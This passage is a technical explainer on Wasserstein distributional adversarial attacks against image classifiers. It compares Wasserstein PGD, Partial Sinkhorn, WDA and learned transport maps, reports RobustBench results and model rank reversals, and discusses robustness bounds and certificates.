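Bai and colleagues avoid the distances by asking what the best attack looks like when the budget is tiny. Let $V(\varepsilon)$ be the highest average loss that any distribution in the Wasserstein ball of radius $\varepsilon$ can produce. For a smooth loss $L$ and $p>1$,

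$$V(\varepsilon)=V(0)+\varepsilon\Upsilon+o(\varepsilon),\qquad \Upsilon=\Big(\mathbb{E}_{P}\,\|\nabla_x L(x,y)\|_*^{\,q}\Big)^{1/q},\qquad \frac1p+\frac1q=1.$$

$V(0)$ is the clean loss, and $o(\varepsilon)$ is an error that becomes negligible relative to $\varepsilon$ as the budget shrinks. $\Upsilon$ is a kind of average of the gradient sizes over the data, and it gives the rate at which the worst-case loss starts to rise.

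The formula comes from treating the loss as linear around each input. If input $i$ has a gradient of size $g_i$, the most that a move of length $r_i$ can add to its loss is $g_i r_i$. The attacker therefore maximises the average of $g_i r_i$ while keeping the average of $r_i^{\,p}$ at or below $\varepsilon^p$. Hölder's inequality, a standard bound on averages of products, gives a maximum of $\varepsilon\Upsilon$, which the attacker reaches with

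$$r_i=\varepsilon\left(\frac{g_i}{\Upsilon}\right)^{q-1}.$$

Inputs with larger gradients move farther, and $p$ determines how much farther. The two images of the previous section, whose losses rise at rates of 1 and 3, show the effect when $\varepsilon=1$:

| $p$ | $q$ | $\Upsilon$ | Move of the image with slope 1 | Move of the image with slope 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\infty$ | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
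| 3 | 1.5 | 2.13 | 0.69 | 1.19 |
| 2 | 2 | 2.24 | 0.45 | 1.34 |
| 1.5 | 3 | 2.41 | 0.17 | 1.55 |

At $p=\infty$, every image moves by $\varepsilon$, regardless of the size of its gradient. If the attacker also measures a change by the largest shift in any colour value, the result is FGSM. As $p$ falls towards 1, the image with the largest gradient receives nearly all of the perturbation, which is why Bai and colleagues mostly leave out $p=1$.

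The theorem requires a limit on how fast the loss can change. Any continuously differentiable loss meets this condition, because colour values lie in a bounded range. A count of errors doesn't, because each input's error jumps from 0 to 1 at the decision boundary, so the attack has to use a surrogate loss instead.

For larger budgets Bai and colleagues repeat the step, as PGD repeats FGSM. Their attack, Wasserstein PGD, applies the update

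$$x^{(k+1)}=\mathrm{Proj}\left(x^{(k)}+\beta\,h(\nabla_x L)\left(\frac{\|\nabla_x L\|_*}{\Upsilon}\right)^{q-1}\right).$$

Here $h$ is the direction of unit length in which the loss rises fastest, and $\beta$ is the step size. In each round the attacker computes the gradient for every test image, combines the gradient sizes into $\Upsilon$, and then moves the images. The length of each image's step depends on the gradients of all the others, so Wasserstein PGD can't finish one image before starting on the next, as ordinary PGD can.

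The projection works on the whole dataset too. If the Wasserstein distance $D$ between the altered and clean sets exceeds $\varepsilon$, the attacker multiplies every move by $\varepsilon/D$. For example, suppose $p=2$, $\varepsilon=1$, and two images have moved by 1 and 3. Then $D=\sqrt{5}$ and the moves shrink to about 0.45 and 1.34. PGD would have cut the second move to 1 and left the first unchanged.

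Computing $D$ exactly means finding the matching between altered and clean images that gives the smallest overall distance. Bai and colleagues found that this took too much computation, so they matched each image with its own altered version. The shortcut is safe because $D$ is the smallest distance any matching can give, so it can't exceed the distance this one gives. The shortcut could leave some of the allowed distance unused if an altered image ended up closer to another clean image of its class than to its own original, but that should hardly ever happen with imperceptible changes to photographs.

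With $p=2$ and Euclidean distance, the update becomes $x+\beta\,\nabla_x L/\Upsilon$, which is gradient ascent with one step size for the whole dataset. If all the test images are joined into one long vector, the budget is a Euclidean ball around that vector and the rescaling is projection onto the ball, so the attack is in effect PGD on a single very large input.

The linear approximation can fail at larger budgets. Bai and colleagues also used the formula to quickly estimate a lower bound on adversarial accuracy without running an attack. At a per-sample budget of 8/255, the estimate for some networks was higher than their accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard collection of strong per-sample attacks, so it was not a true lower bound. They explain that most of the networks are no longer close to linear at this budget, so the formula underestimates how much the loss can rise. Repeating the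 step helps because each round uses a new gradient, but the theorem gives no guarantee about where the repeated steps end.

### A loss that ignores existing errors

The choice of surrogate matters more under a shared budget than under a limit on each input. Suppose a two-class model gives the true label a probability of 0.9 on one image and 0.1 on another, so it already misclassifies the second. With cross-entropy, the gradient is proportional to one minus the probability of the true label, so if the images are otherwise equally sensitive, the second image's gradient is nine times as large. At $p=2$ that image also moves nine times as far, and because the budget is measured in squared distance, it uses 98.8% of the budget without adding a new error.

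This would do no harm under a per-sample limit, because the misclassified image's allowance could not have been used on any other image.

Bai and colleagues start from the difference of logits ratio (DLR), a loss that AutoAttack uses. Let $z_y$ be the score of the true label and $z_{(1)}\ge z_{(2)}\ge z_{(3)}$ the three highest scores. For a correctly classified image the loss is

$$\mathrm{DLR}=-\frac{z_y-z_{(2)}}{z_{(1)}-z_{(3)}}.$$

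For a correctly classified image, the DLR lies between $-1$ and 0 and reaches 0 when the true label ties with its closest rival. Multiplying all the scores by ten leaves it unchanged, so a network can't look more robust just because its scores are large. Past the boundary, the DLR becomes positive and can keep rising, which again rewards the attacker for making a wrong answer worse. The rectified version, ReDLR, keeps the formula for correctly classified images and sets the loss to zero for all others. A misclassified image then has no gradient and doesn't move. An image that crosses the boundary during the attack also stops, although a later rescaling may pull it back to the correct side, where it starts to move again.

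In the experiments, the attack achieved the extra drop in accuracy that the theory predicts when it used ReDLR, but fell short with cross-entropy and the unrectified DLR.

Rectification handles images that are already misclassified, but not those too far from an error to flip. Suppose four images lie at distances 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 4 from an error, with equal gradients, $p=2$ and $\varepsilon=1$. The squared moves may then add up to 4. Flipping the first three images takes 3.5, so the best attack leaves only the fourth correct. An attacker who follows gradients doesn't know the distances and moves the third and fourth images by equal amounts. After the first two images have crossed, 2.75 remains, enough to move each of the other two by about 1.17. Neither reaches an error, so accuracy stays at 50%, whereas the best attack would lower it to 25%.

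### Partial Sinkhorn

Bertolace, Gatsis and Margellos (2026), in *Machine Learning Adversarial Attacks using Partial Sinkhorn Optimization*, address the same waste of budget with a different method. They use a $W_1$ budget and allow each input only one new position. They choose that position by rewriting the change to each image as a transport problem within the image.

The rewriting treats an image $x_i$ as brightness spread over $d$ pixels. A matrix $P_i$ lists how much brightness goes from each pixel $j$ to each pixel $k$. Its row sums must equal the original image, and its column sums must equal the altered image, $v_i$. Moving a unit of brightness to another pixel adds 2 to the matrix's score, and leaving it in place adds nothing. Each move lowers one pixel by a unit and raises another by a unit, so the lowest possible score equals the total absolute change to the image.

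Wong and colleagues also move brightness between pixels, but they weight each movement by its distance and limit each image separately. Partial Sinkhorn ignores the distance between pixels and applies one budget $\zeta$ to all the images together. The transport within an image is a computational device, unrelated to the Wasserstein distance between datasets. It does prevent the attacker from changing an image's total brightness.

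So far the problem is only the old one in new notation. The new ingredient is an entropy term. The attacker now minimises

$$-\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell(v_i,y_i)+\frac{\lambda}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j,k}P_{i,jk}\log P_{i,jk},$$

where $\ell$ is the classification loss and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the second sum. That sum is lowest when a plan spreads brightness over many destinations, so the term discourages extreme moves.

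If the loss is convex in the input, like the logistic loss of a linear classifier, the objective is one convex function minus another. Such problems can have many local solutions, but a standard method, the convex–concave procedure, makes steady progress on them by replacing the loss with its tangent at the current images. A convex function never lies below its tangent, so the real loss rises at least as much as the tangent does, and any improvement in the simplified problem also improves the real one.

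The simplified problem has a nearly explicit solution. Let $s_k$ be the slope of the loss with respect to pixel $k$, and $C_{jk}$ the cost of moving brightness from $j$ to $k$. For each image,

$$P_{jk}=x_j\,\frac{\exp(s_k/\lambda-\gamma C_{jk})}{\sum_l \exp(s_l/\lambda-\gamma C_{jl})}.$$

The algorithm divides each pixel's brightness among destination pixels, sending more to those that raise the loss and less to those with a higher transport cost. The multiplier $\gamma$ controls how strongly transport cost is penalized, and it is the same for all images because they share one budget. The algorithm adjusts $\gamma$ by Newton's method until the average cost fits the budget. It then computes the altered images from the column sums, recomputes the slopes there and repeats the process.

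The classical Sinkhorn algorithm rescales the rows and columns of a matrix in turn until both have the required sums. The method here is called "partial" because only the rows have a required sum, since the altered image is what the attacker wants to find. Bertolace and colleagues prove that if any subsequence of the iterates converges, its limit satisfies the first-order conditions for an optimum of the penalised problem, though it may not be the best attack.

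Entropy should keep the attacker from concentrating on inputs that the model already misclassifies. Without it, the simplified problem is a linear program, in which every unit of brightness moved between the same two pixels brings the same gain. The budget therefore goes to the images with the steepest loss, which under the logistic loss are usually the misclassified ones, until they have no useful brightness left to move. Entropy reduces the benefit of each further unit moved, which spreads the budget across more images.

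But the term never checks whether an image is misclassified. By the formula above, an image with a steeper loss still sends more brightness towards the pixels that raise the loss. So Partial Sinkhorn only discourages pushing misclassified images further, whereas ReDLR leaves them alone by construction. Entropy can also use up budget without changing the image. Suppose an image has a total brightness of 1, split equally between two pixels, and its loss has no slope, so the attacker gains nothing by changing it. With $\gamma=1$, about 12% of each pixel's brightness moves to the other pixel. These moves cancel out, but they still count 0.24 against the budget.

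Small experiments suggest that this is enough. Bertolace and colleagues fitted a linear classifier to 1,000 points in the plane. The attack pushed misclassified points towards the edge of the permitted area when it lacked the entropy term, but with the term included, points near the decision boundary moved just far enough to cross it. They then trained linear classifiers to tell 0 from 1 and 3 from 8 in MNIST, and compared their attack, Partial Sinkhorn, with FGSM by the total absolute change per image, averaged over the test set. For the same amount of change, Partial Sinkhorn lowered accuracy more than FGSM, most clearly when the change was small. At larger amounts the two attacks did about equally well. Partial Sinkhorn took 7 rounds of linearisation and 56 inner iterations on average.

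The comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of sharing the budget. FGSM changes every pixel by the same amount, including pixels that barely affect the score. On a linear classifier, an attacker who spends the same total change on the most heavily weighted pixels does better than FGSM, even with a separate limit for each image. Measuring by total absolute change therefore favours the attack designed for that measure. The distance to an error is also easy to compute for a linear classifier, so an exact attack was available for comparison. On a deep network the loss is generally not convex in the input, and the convergence proof no longer applies.

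### Searching first and allocating later

The Wasserstein distributional attack (WDA) of Le and colleagues returns to the knapsack problem, using estimated distances. It first collects possible destinations for each input, then sets how much weight to send to each destination.

From a correctly classified image, the search follows a separate path toward each of the highest-scoring wrong labels. It uses three such labels on CIFAR-10, five on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, and ten on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Each step has length $\varepsilon/4$ and goes in the direction that most raises the wrong label's score relative to the true label's. A path stops at the first image that the model misclassifies, so its last step has one correctly classified end and one misclassified end. The algorithm tests the midpoint of that step and keeps the half that still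 has one end of each kind. Eight rounds of this locate a boundary crossing to within about a thousandth of $\varepsilon$. Of the errors found along all the paths, the algorithm keeps the one closest to the original image.

A path may go farther than $\varepsilon$ from the original, since the attacker couldn't otherwise make use of a shared budget. Each path has at most 16 steps, which limits it to a distance of $4\varepsilon$. This cut-off has little effect at $p=2$, where no attack can move more than a sixteenth of the weight that far. At $p=1$ the limit is a quarter of the weight, so the cut-off could matter more.

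Other attacks can also supply the destinations. PGD, for example, isn't designed to stop at the boundary and often returns an image well beyond it. When an error comes from another attack, WDA bisects the straight line between the original and that image to find a nearer error on the line. It may still miss a closer error in a different direction.

The second stage is a linear program. Let $c$ range over the destinations collected for input $i$, always including the input's original position, and let $w_{i,c}$ be the weight sent to $c$. The attacker solves

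$$\max_{w\ge 0}\ \sum_{i,c} w_{i,c}\,\ell(c)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_c w_{i,c}=\frac1N\ \text{for each } i,\qquad \sum_{i,c} d(x_i,c)^p\,w_{i,c}\le\varepsilon^p.$$

If $\ell$ counts errors, only the nearest one found for each input matters, and the program reduces to the knapsack.

The example with four inputs at distances 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 from an error shows how much the refinement can help. At $p=2$ and $\varepsilon=1$ the true adversarial accuracy was 32.8%. Suppose an attack finds errors for the first three inputs at distances 1, 2 and 4, and none for the last. The linear program then gives an accuracy of 56.3%. If bisection shortens the distances to 0.6, 1.2 and 2.5, the figure falls to 41.2%. It remains above 32.8% because the distances are still too long.

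An optimal solution needs at most $N+1$ destinations with positive weight, however many the search has collected. The linear program has $N$ constraints that fix the weight of each input and one for the budget, and a program of this form always has an optimal solution with no more positive variables than constraints. Every input needs at least one destination, so at most one input has to be split between two. If two inputs are both split, the attacker can shift a little weight between the first input's destinations and offset the effect on the budget by shifting weight between the second's. The total loss changes at a constant rate, so either this shift or its reverse does not reduce the loss. The attacker can continue in that direction until one of the splits disappears.

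WDA gives a valid lower bound on the worst-case error even if its search is poor, though the bound is then looser. WDA outputs a distribution within the attacker's budget, so the worst distribution in the ball causes at least as much error.

The duality theorem gives an upper bound on the damage, but only if the attacker solves the penalised problem exactly for every input, which is hard for neural networks. If a gradient search falls short of the maximum, the computed value may be lower than the true worst case, and then it is not an upper bound.

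WDA uses gradients to find errors, then counts errors to allocate the weight. An attacker who allocated weight to maximise cross-entropy instead could favour an uncertain correct answer over an actual error. With ten classes, an image can be classified correctly with a cross-entropy of almost $\log 10\approx 2.30$, if the true label is barely more probable than nine equally probable alternatives. Another image can be misclassified with a cross-entropy just above $\log 2\approx 0.69$, if the true label is slightly less probable than one other label and the rest have almost no probability.

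### Learning a map

All three attacks return an altered version of a particular dataset, so the attacker has to run the search again for a new photograph. A generative model can instead represent the altered distribution as a rule that also applies to new data.

Cheng, Zhu and Xie (2026), in *Generative Models for Decision-Making under Distributional Shift*, describe this approach for operations research, where planners want to test decisions about stock or electricity supply under bad but plausible conditions. They represent the altered distribution by a transport map $T$, which turns a data point $x$ drawn from the clean distribution into a draw $T(x)$ from the altered one. If $x$ is past demand for a product, the simplest map adds a constant to represent a general rise in demand. A more flexible map can come from a flow model, in which a learned velocity field moves each point along a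 path.

The penalised problem of the previous section suggests how to train such a map for an attack: choose the parameters of $T$ to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\big[\ell(T(x),y)-\gamma\,\|T(x)-x\|^2\big].$$

One set of parameters then replaces a separate search for every image. A map sends each point to a single place, so it can't split an input as WDA does. This doesn't limit the attack when the data have a smooth density, because the optimal transport plan under $W_2$ is then itself a map, by Brenier's theorem. The form of the map is more restrictive. A smooth map moves neighbouring points in similar ways, so it will miss errors that need a different perturbation for each image. Cheng and colleagues value maps partly because they can preserve structure in the data, such as how quantities depend on one another or develop over time, which may justify a weaker attack in a stress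 test.

The methods differ in what the attacker settles beforehand and what is left to optimise:

| Method | Fixed in advance | Optimised |
|---|---|---|
| Wasserstein PGD | A surrogate loss; each input moves whole | The positions of all inputs together |
| Partial Sinkhorn | A $W_1$ budget; the strength of the entropy term; the total brightness of each image; each input moves whole | Where brightness goes within each image, with one price for the whole dataset |
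| WDA | The possible destinations, after a separate search for each input | How much weight goes to each destination |
| Learned map | The form of the map | Its parameters, shared by all inputs |

Le and colleagues also combine the methods, using the output of Wasserstein PGD as one source of destinations for WDA. The linear program can then reclaim budget from images that moved without reaching an error. When the attacker counts errors, separating the search for destinations from the allocation of budget loses nothing in principle, because the best destination for an input is its nearest error at any budget. With a smooth loss, the best destination depends on the penalty on distance moved, which isn't yet known when the search fixes the destinations.

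## What do these attacks show about a model's robustness?

A ResNet-18, a fairly small image network, trained to resist attacks labels 84.59% of the CIFAR-10 test photographs correctly. AutoAttack lowers its accuracy to 55.54% by changing each colour value by at most 8/255. WDA, which can share the same budget among the photographs, lowers it to 25.19% at $p=2$ and 12.89% at $p=1$. The first round of these experiments, by Le, Dao and colleagues (2025) in *Tight Robustness Certificates and Wasserstein Distributional Attacks for Deep Neural Networks*, had left accuracies of 27.38% and 15.23%. The revised attack lowered each figure by more than two points, and a better attack might lower them further.

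AutoAttack combines four per-sample attacks and counts an image as correctly classified only if all four fail on it. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their step size automatically, one using cross-entropy and the other the DLR loss. The third searches for the misclassified input closest to the original image, and the fourth, Square Attack, searches at random without using gradients. Combining different attacks helps find nearby errors that a single attack would miss because the network's gradients are misleading. RobustBench, a public collection of trained networks, ranks its entries by their accuracy under AutoAttack.

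Before WDA, the only measurements under a shared budget came from Wasserstein PGD. On the same ResNet-18 at $p=2$, that attack left accuracy at 46.71%, close to the 46.58% that Bai and colleagues had reported. This overstated the network's robustness by more than 21 points. Le and colleagues attribute the overstatement to the attack's projection, which lets images that need large perturbations to be misclassified use up budget.

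The surrogate loss made an even larger difference. Bai and colleagues averaged accuracy over the leading RobustBench networks, with a budget of 8/255. Average accuracy was 57.66% under AutoAttack. Under Wasserstein PGD at $p=2$, it was 45.46% with ReDLR, 61.32% with cross-entropy and 79.00% with the unrectified DLR. The true accuracy at $p=2$ can't be higher than AutoAttack's figure, so the 79.00% shows only that the attack failed.

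### Twenty networks

The first round of WDA experiments covered 20 RobustBench networks, and the revised round 18. Thirteen of the 20 classify CIFAR-10. For six of those, the budget was a Euclidean distance of 0.5, which is what it takes to shift a third of an image's colour values by 4/255. The averages, in per cent, are:

| Data and budget | Clean | AutoAttack | Wasserstein PGD, $p=2$ | WDA, $p=2$ | WDA, $p=1$ |
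|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 per colour value (7 networks) | 91.8 | 67.2 | 53.3 | 39.9 | 27.3 |
| CIFAR-10, Euclidean distance 0.5 (6 networks) | 91.4 | 75.5 | 62.7 | 54.9 | 43.3 |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 per colour value (3 networks) | 70.6 | 35.2 | 21.4 | 9.8 | 5.7 |
| ImageNet, 4/255 per colour value (4 networks) | 76.9 | 56.7 | 47.6 | 30.4 | 17.9 |

Accuracy falls in the same order on every dataset. The amount Wasserstein PGD missed ranged from 0.6 points on one network to 19.2 on another.

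AutoAttack also misses some errors. On three of the four ImageNet networks, a version of WDA that keeps to the per-sample limit raised the error rate 1.4 to 1.7 points higher than AutoAttack did.

Being able to split inputs doesn't by itself make an attack strong. The first round included a simple attack that moves half the weight of every image and leaves the other half in place. At $p=2$, each moved half can travel up to $\sqrt2\,\varepsilon$. This attack left the ResNet-18 with 63.86% accuracy, so it was weaker than AutoAttack. It could not have pushed accuracy below 42.3%, half the clean accuracy, because half the weight of every correctly classified image stays in place.

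### What the drop means

Le and colleagues conclude that benchmarks such as AutoAttack "significantly overestimate" robustness. That is true if the attacker has a budget shared across images. If each image has its own limit, 55.54% remains the best available estimate for the ResNet-18. Lowering $p$ makes the attacker stronger, but raising the per-image limit could cause a similar drop in accuracy. For example, on this network, PGD with a per-image limit of 4/255 left 72.74% accuracy, and Wasserstein PGD at $p=2$ with half that budget left 73.87%.

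A large drop in accuracy at $p=1$ could also mean that the attacker has changed some pictures beyond recognition. The ResNet-18 figures allow a rough check. WDA at $p=1$ makes the network wrong on 87.11% of the weight, and AutoAttack on 44.46%, so the images that only WDA flips make up at least 42.65% of the test set. Since the average move over the whole set can't exceed $\varepsilon$, the average move within this group is at most $\varepsilon/0.4265$, or about 19/255 per colour value. WDA's search never goes beyond $4\varepsilon$, which is 32/255, or an eighth of the range from black to full brightness. Changes of that size may well be visible, but they are far too small to turn a picture of a cat into one of a dog.

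### Do models change rank?

A shared Euclidean budget of 0.5 lowered accuracy by different amounts in the six networks tested with it, so the per-sample leaderboard alone isn't enough to choose between them. The table names each network by its type and its paper's first author. In a WideResNet's name, the first number is the depth and the second is the width.

| Network | AutoAttack | Wasserstein PGD, $p=2$ | WDA, $p=2$ | WDA, $p=1$ |
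|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-70-16 (Wang) | 84.97 | 70.09 | 66.73 | 55.57 |
| WideResNet-28-10 (Wang) | 83.68 | 68.65 | 68.10 | 57.42 |
| WideResNet-34-10 (Sehwag) | 77.24 | 67.96 | 53.13 | 39.25 |
| ResNet-18 (Sehwag) | 74.41 | 65.02 | 58.64 | 48.40 |
| WideResNet-28-10 (Rony) | 66.44 | 51.15 | 39.94 | 27.79 |
| WideResNet-28-4 (Ding) | 66.09 | 53.47 | 42.89 | 31.35 |

The networks form three pairs with similar accuracy under AutoAttack, and the order within every pair reverses under WDA. The largest reversal is in the middle pair, where the ResNet-18 is 2.8 points behind under AutoAttack but 9.2 points ahead under WDA at $p=1$. Under Wasserstein PGD, only the last pair reverses. The smaller network moves ahead in all three pairs, but this isn't a general rule, since Wang's larger network stays ahead of the smaller one among the seven CIFAR-10 networks with a budget of 8/255.

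In that group of seven, a WideResNet-28-10 by Xu and colleagues changes rank the most. It ranks sixth under AutoAttack, second at $p=2$ and first at $p=1$. In the revised experiments, it ranks second at both values of $p$. Among all 20 networks, 45 pairs were tested on the same data with the same budget, and 11 of those pairs change order between AutoAttack and WDA at $p=1$. The only change on ImageNet disappears if one ranks the networks by the strongest per-sample attack in the study instead of AutoAttack.

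Wasserstein PGD also changed the ranking of networks. In the per-model results of Bai and colleagues, two WideResNet-70-16 networks have almost the same accuracy when each image has its own limit of 8/255, 66.58% and 66.11%, but under Wasserstein PGD at $p=2$ their accuracies fall to 47.97% and 59.34%. A ResNet-18 trained by the same method as the second network keeps 51.17%, more than the first, although it is 8 points less accurate than the first when each image has its own limit. Two other networks switch order, with one falling from 51.56% to 29.66% and the other from 43.93% to 37.86%.

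Such reversals can happen because, under a shared budget, the result also depends on how far beyond $\varepsilon$ the surviving images lie. The networks of Xu and of Ding fit this explanation, since both were trained with methods that target the decision boundary or the distance to it.

These results could also arise because WDA's search works less well on some networks. WDA has to find errors before it can allocate any budget, so a network on which its search fails more often will look more robust. On Xu's network, the per-sample version of WDA left 2.5 points more accuracy than AutoAttack, compared with less than 0.8 points more on the other six networks in the group. Bai and colleagues left one of Ding's networks out of their own comparison at 8/255 because PGD and AutoAttack gave very different results on it. Xu's network stayed near the top in the revised experiments, which suggests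 that weak searching doesn't fully explain the climb, but it may explain part of it.

Models do change rank, but a gap of one or two points under a single attack is poor evidence of a change. The reversal between Sehwag's two networks is stronger evidence, because it is large and because WDA's per-sample results on both networks are within 0.3 points of AutoAttack's.

### The share of accuracy that survives

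Bai and colleagues measure robustness by the accuracy ratio

$$\mathcal R_\varepsilon=\frac{A_\varepsilon}{A},$$

where $A$ is the clean accuracy and $A_\varepsilon$ the adversarial accuracy. The ratio is 1 if the attack does no damage and 0 if it removes all accuracy. For the ResNet-18 at the start of this section it is 0.66 under AutoAttack, 0.30 under WDA at $p=2$ and 0.15 at $p=1$.

The ratio separates robustness from clean accuracy. Of the two WideResNet-70-16 networks above, the one with 66.58% under per-sample attack has the higher adversarial accuracy, but it keeps 72% of its clean accuracy of 92.23%, while the other keeps 74% of its 88.74%. The ratio can mislead on its own, though. A classifier that answers "cat" to every photograph has a clean accuracy of 10% on ten equally common classes, and no attack can lower it, so its ratio is a perfect 1. Bai and colleagues therefore summarise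 a network by its clean and adversarial accuracy together.

Computing $A_\varepsilon$ takes a long time, and they offer a shortcut based on the average loss. Let $C$ be the average loss on correctly classified clean images and $M$ the average on misclassified ones. The clean loss is then

$$V(0)=A\,C+(1-A)\,M.$$

Suppose an attack lowers the accuracy to $A_\varepsilon$, and that the average loss within each group doesn't fall. The loss after the attack is at least $A_\varepsilon C+(1-A_\varepsilon)M$, and it can't exceed the worst-case loss $V(\varepsilon)$. Subtracting the first equation and rearranging gives

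$$\frac{A_\varepsilon}{A}\ \ge\ \frac{M-V(\varepsilon)}{M-V(0)}\ \approx\ \frac{M-V(0)-\varepsilon\Upsilon}{M-V(0)}.$$

The last step replaces the worst-case loss with its first-order approximation, which needs only one gradient per image. If $A$ is 85%, $C$ is 0.3 and $M$ is 2.3, the clean loss is 0.6. If the worst attack raises it to 1.1, the ratio is at least $1.2/1.7$, or 0.71, and the adversarial accuracy is at least 60%.

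The assumption about the two groups can fail because an image that has only just crossed the boundary has a much lower loss than a typical misclassified one. In the example, an attacker might push 40% of the data just over the boundary, where the loss is 0.8. The average loss would then be 0.8, within the permitted 1.1, but accuracy would be 45%, below the supposed minimum of 60%.

The theorem excludes such cases with two conditions. First, the classifier must keep some accuracy and make some errors under every permitted attack. Second, an attack may shift the set of correctly classified images and the set of misclassified images only by distances that become negligible relative to $\varepsilon$. Taken literally, the second condition is too strict for a finite test set, because shifting every correctly classified image by $\varepsilon$ violates it even if no prediction changes.

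For $p>1$ and a tiny budget, the bound still holds on a finite test set. The share of errors the attacker can add grows like $\varepsilon^p$, so for small enough $\varepsilon$ it is less than the bound's allowance, which grows like $\varepsilon$. The published version of the paper calls the bounds "asymptotically certified". Experiments are needed to check whether they hold at the budgets people actually use.

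The one-step estimates are fast. For 100 images and a per-sample budget of 8/255, AutoAttack took an average of 175 seconds on ResNet-18 networks and 2,369 seconds on WideResNet-70-16 networks, while the one-step estimates took 0.49 and 1.46 seconds. They were also about 50 times faster than 50-step PGD attacks, which ran for between 1 and 12 hours.

Bai and colleagues tested the bounds on all 60 RobustBench networks for limits on each colour value and all 20 for Euclidean limits. They found the bounds reliable at small budgets but not at a per-sample budget of 8/255, where the linear approximation is inaccurate for most networks. With a shared budget, the gap between the upper and lower estimates varied widely across networks. They improved the lower estimate by running 5 or 50 steps of Wasserstein PGD to approximate $V(\varepsilon)$. Five steps took about five times as much computation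 as the one-step bound, and fifty steps took about ten times as much as five.

These tests are weaker evidence for the bound at $p=2$ than they seem. They compare the bound with the accuracy under Wasserstein PGD, but WDA has since found many errors that this attack misses at larger budgets. A supposed lower bound can therefore be below the measured accuracy and still be above the true worst-case accuracy. Running the attack for longer doesn't remove this risk, because the loss it reaches is still only a lower estimate of the worst-case loss, and too low a loss makes the bound on accuracy too high.

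### From a test set to new data

A Wasserstein ball offers a route from robustness to performance on unseen data. Suppose the training set and the test set are both random samples from one source. If each lies within $\varepsilon$ of that source, they lie within $2\varepsilon$ of each other, so the test set is one of the distributions that an attacker with a budget of $2\varepsilon$ could have produced from the training set. The test accuracy can't be lower than the training accuracy under the worst such attack. Bai and colleagues turn this into a guarantee that

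$$\text{test accuracy}\ \ge\ \text{training accuracy}\times(\text{lower bound on } \mathcal R_{2\varepsilon})+o(\varepsilon)$$

with a probability of at least $1-2K\exp(-K\varepsilon^n\min\{M',N\})$. Here $N$ and $M'$ are the sizes of the two sets, $n$ is the number of values that describe an input, and $K$ is a constant that depends on $p$ and $n$. A companion result bounds the accuracy that an attack would remove on the source itself.

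For photographs, $n$ is so large that the guarantee is empty unless the constants are extraordinarily favourable. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, and $(8/255)^{3072}$ is about $10^{-4619}$. Multiplying by 10,000 test images hardly helps, so the exponential stays at practically 1. The bound on the expected distance between a sample and its source also barely shrinks as images are added. It scales like $N^{-1/n}$, which is 1 for a single image and 0.996 for 50,000. Reducing that factor to 0.5 would take $2^{3072}$ images.

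The fixed labels also make the distance infinite whenever a random sample's class frequencies differ from those of its source, and the two rarely match exactly. Bai and colleagues mention another researcher's bound that avoids the dependence on dimension under stronger assumptions about the data, and they leave an empirical check of their own guarantees to future work. For now, the link between distributional attacks and unseen photographs is an argument that robustness should help, with no reliable estimate of how much.

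### Ranking models by the wrong loss

Le and colleagues show that one model can have a lower worst-case cross-entropy than another but a higher worst-case error, a problem they call surrogate loss misalignment. This matters because robust training and many certificates use cross-entropy on the assumption that a model with a lower worst-case loss will also make fewer errors.

Worst-case cross-entropy can rank a useless model above one that makes far fewer errors. Suppose there are ten equally common classes and a model ignores its input, always giving each class a probability of about 10%, with "cat" very slightly ahead. Its cross-entropy is about $\log 10$, or 2.30, its error rate is 90%, and no attack changes either figure. A second model is wrong on 30% of the data under the worst attack, but on those images it gives the true label a probability of only 1 in 10,000. Each of these errors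 has a loss of 9.21, so the second model's average loss is at least 2.76, which is higher than the first model's.

Collecting more data wouldn't fix this, because error rate and cross-entropy measure different things. A confident mistake counts once towards the error rate, but its cross-entropy can be arbitrarily large.

A shared budget makes the gap wider, and at $p=1$ a theorem about ReLU networks shows how far it can go. Le and colleagues prove that the worst-case cross-entropy satisfies

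$$V(0)+l\,\varepsilon\ \le\ V(\varepsilon)\ \le\ V(0)+L\,\varepsilon .$$

The constant $l$ is the fastest rate at which a wrong label's score can gain on the true label's score along an endless straight line within one linear region of the network. To reach the lower limit, the attacker moves a weight of $\varepsilon/r$ from a single image a distance $r$ along that line, so the total change to the distribution is $\varepsilon$ for any $r$. The loss on the moved weight rises by roughly $l\,r$, which raises the average loss by roughly $l\,\varepsilon$.

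With $l=10$ and $\varepsilon=0.03$, the attacker can move 1% of the weight a distance of 3 or 0.01% of it a distance of 300. Both attacks raise the average loss by about 0.3, and this approximation improves with distance. The first adds at most one percentage point of errors, and the second at most 0.01 percentage points. By moving less weight farther, an attack can therefore get arbitrarily close to a 0.3 rise in average cross-entropy while adding almost no errors.

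Colour values lie between 0 and 1, which limits how far an attacker can move a real image. Still, at $p=1$ with $\varepsilon=8/255$, the budget is enough to move 3.1% of a test set across the full colour range. If the loss keeps rising steeply over that distance, an attacker may raise cross-entropy more by moving those few images that far than by flipping the predictions on many images close to the decision boundary. Worst-case cross-entropy then measures how wrong a few predictions can become, and finding how many can become wrong requires counting errors.

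### Certificates

An attack shows that accuracy can fall to a certain level, while a certificate proves that it can't fall below some other level. The worst-case accuracy lies between the two. The right-hand side of the theorem above is a certificate for cross-entropy. $L$ is a Lipschitz constant, which limits how fast the loss can change with the input. With Euclidean distance, $L$ is $\sqrt2$ times the greatest factor by which the network stretches a small change to the input, over all its linear regions. The $\sqrt2$ appears because the loss depends on the difference between two scores.

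The usual way to get such a constant is to multiply together the greatest stretch of each layer. This is quick, but the result is often far too large, because a layer may shrink the direction that the previous layer stretches most. Checking each linear region gives a tighter constant. For a toy network with two inputs, two classes and eight hidden units, Le and colleagues found that the upper and lower limits met. Checking every region is impractical for a large network.

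Even the smallest valid Lipschitz constant can overstate how much an attack can raise the loss, because the loss may be steepest where that doesn't help the attacker. In an example from the same paper, the loss rises at a rate of 1 near the origin and ½ farther out, and the data consist of one point in the outer part. The Lipschitz constant is 1, but the worst-case loss rises by only $\varepsilon/2$.

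The paper extends its bounds to networks with smooth units, including transformers. For these networks, the available bound on $L$ grows like $n^{H/2}$, where $n$ is the input size and $H$ is the number of layers. With 12 layers and an input size of 100, this factor is a trillion, so the certificate is far too loose to use.

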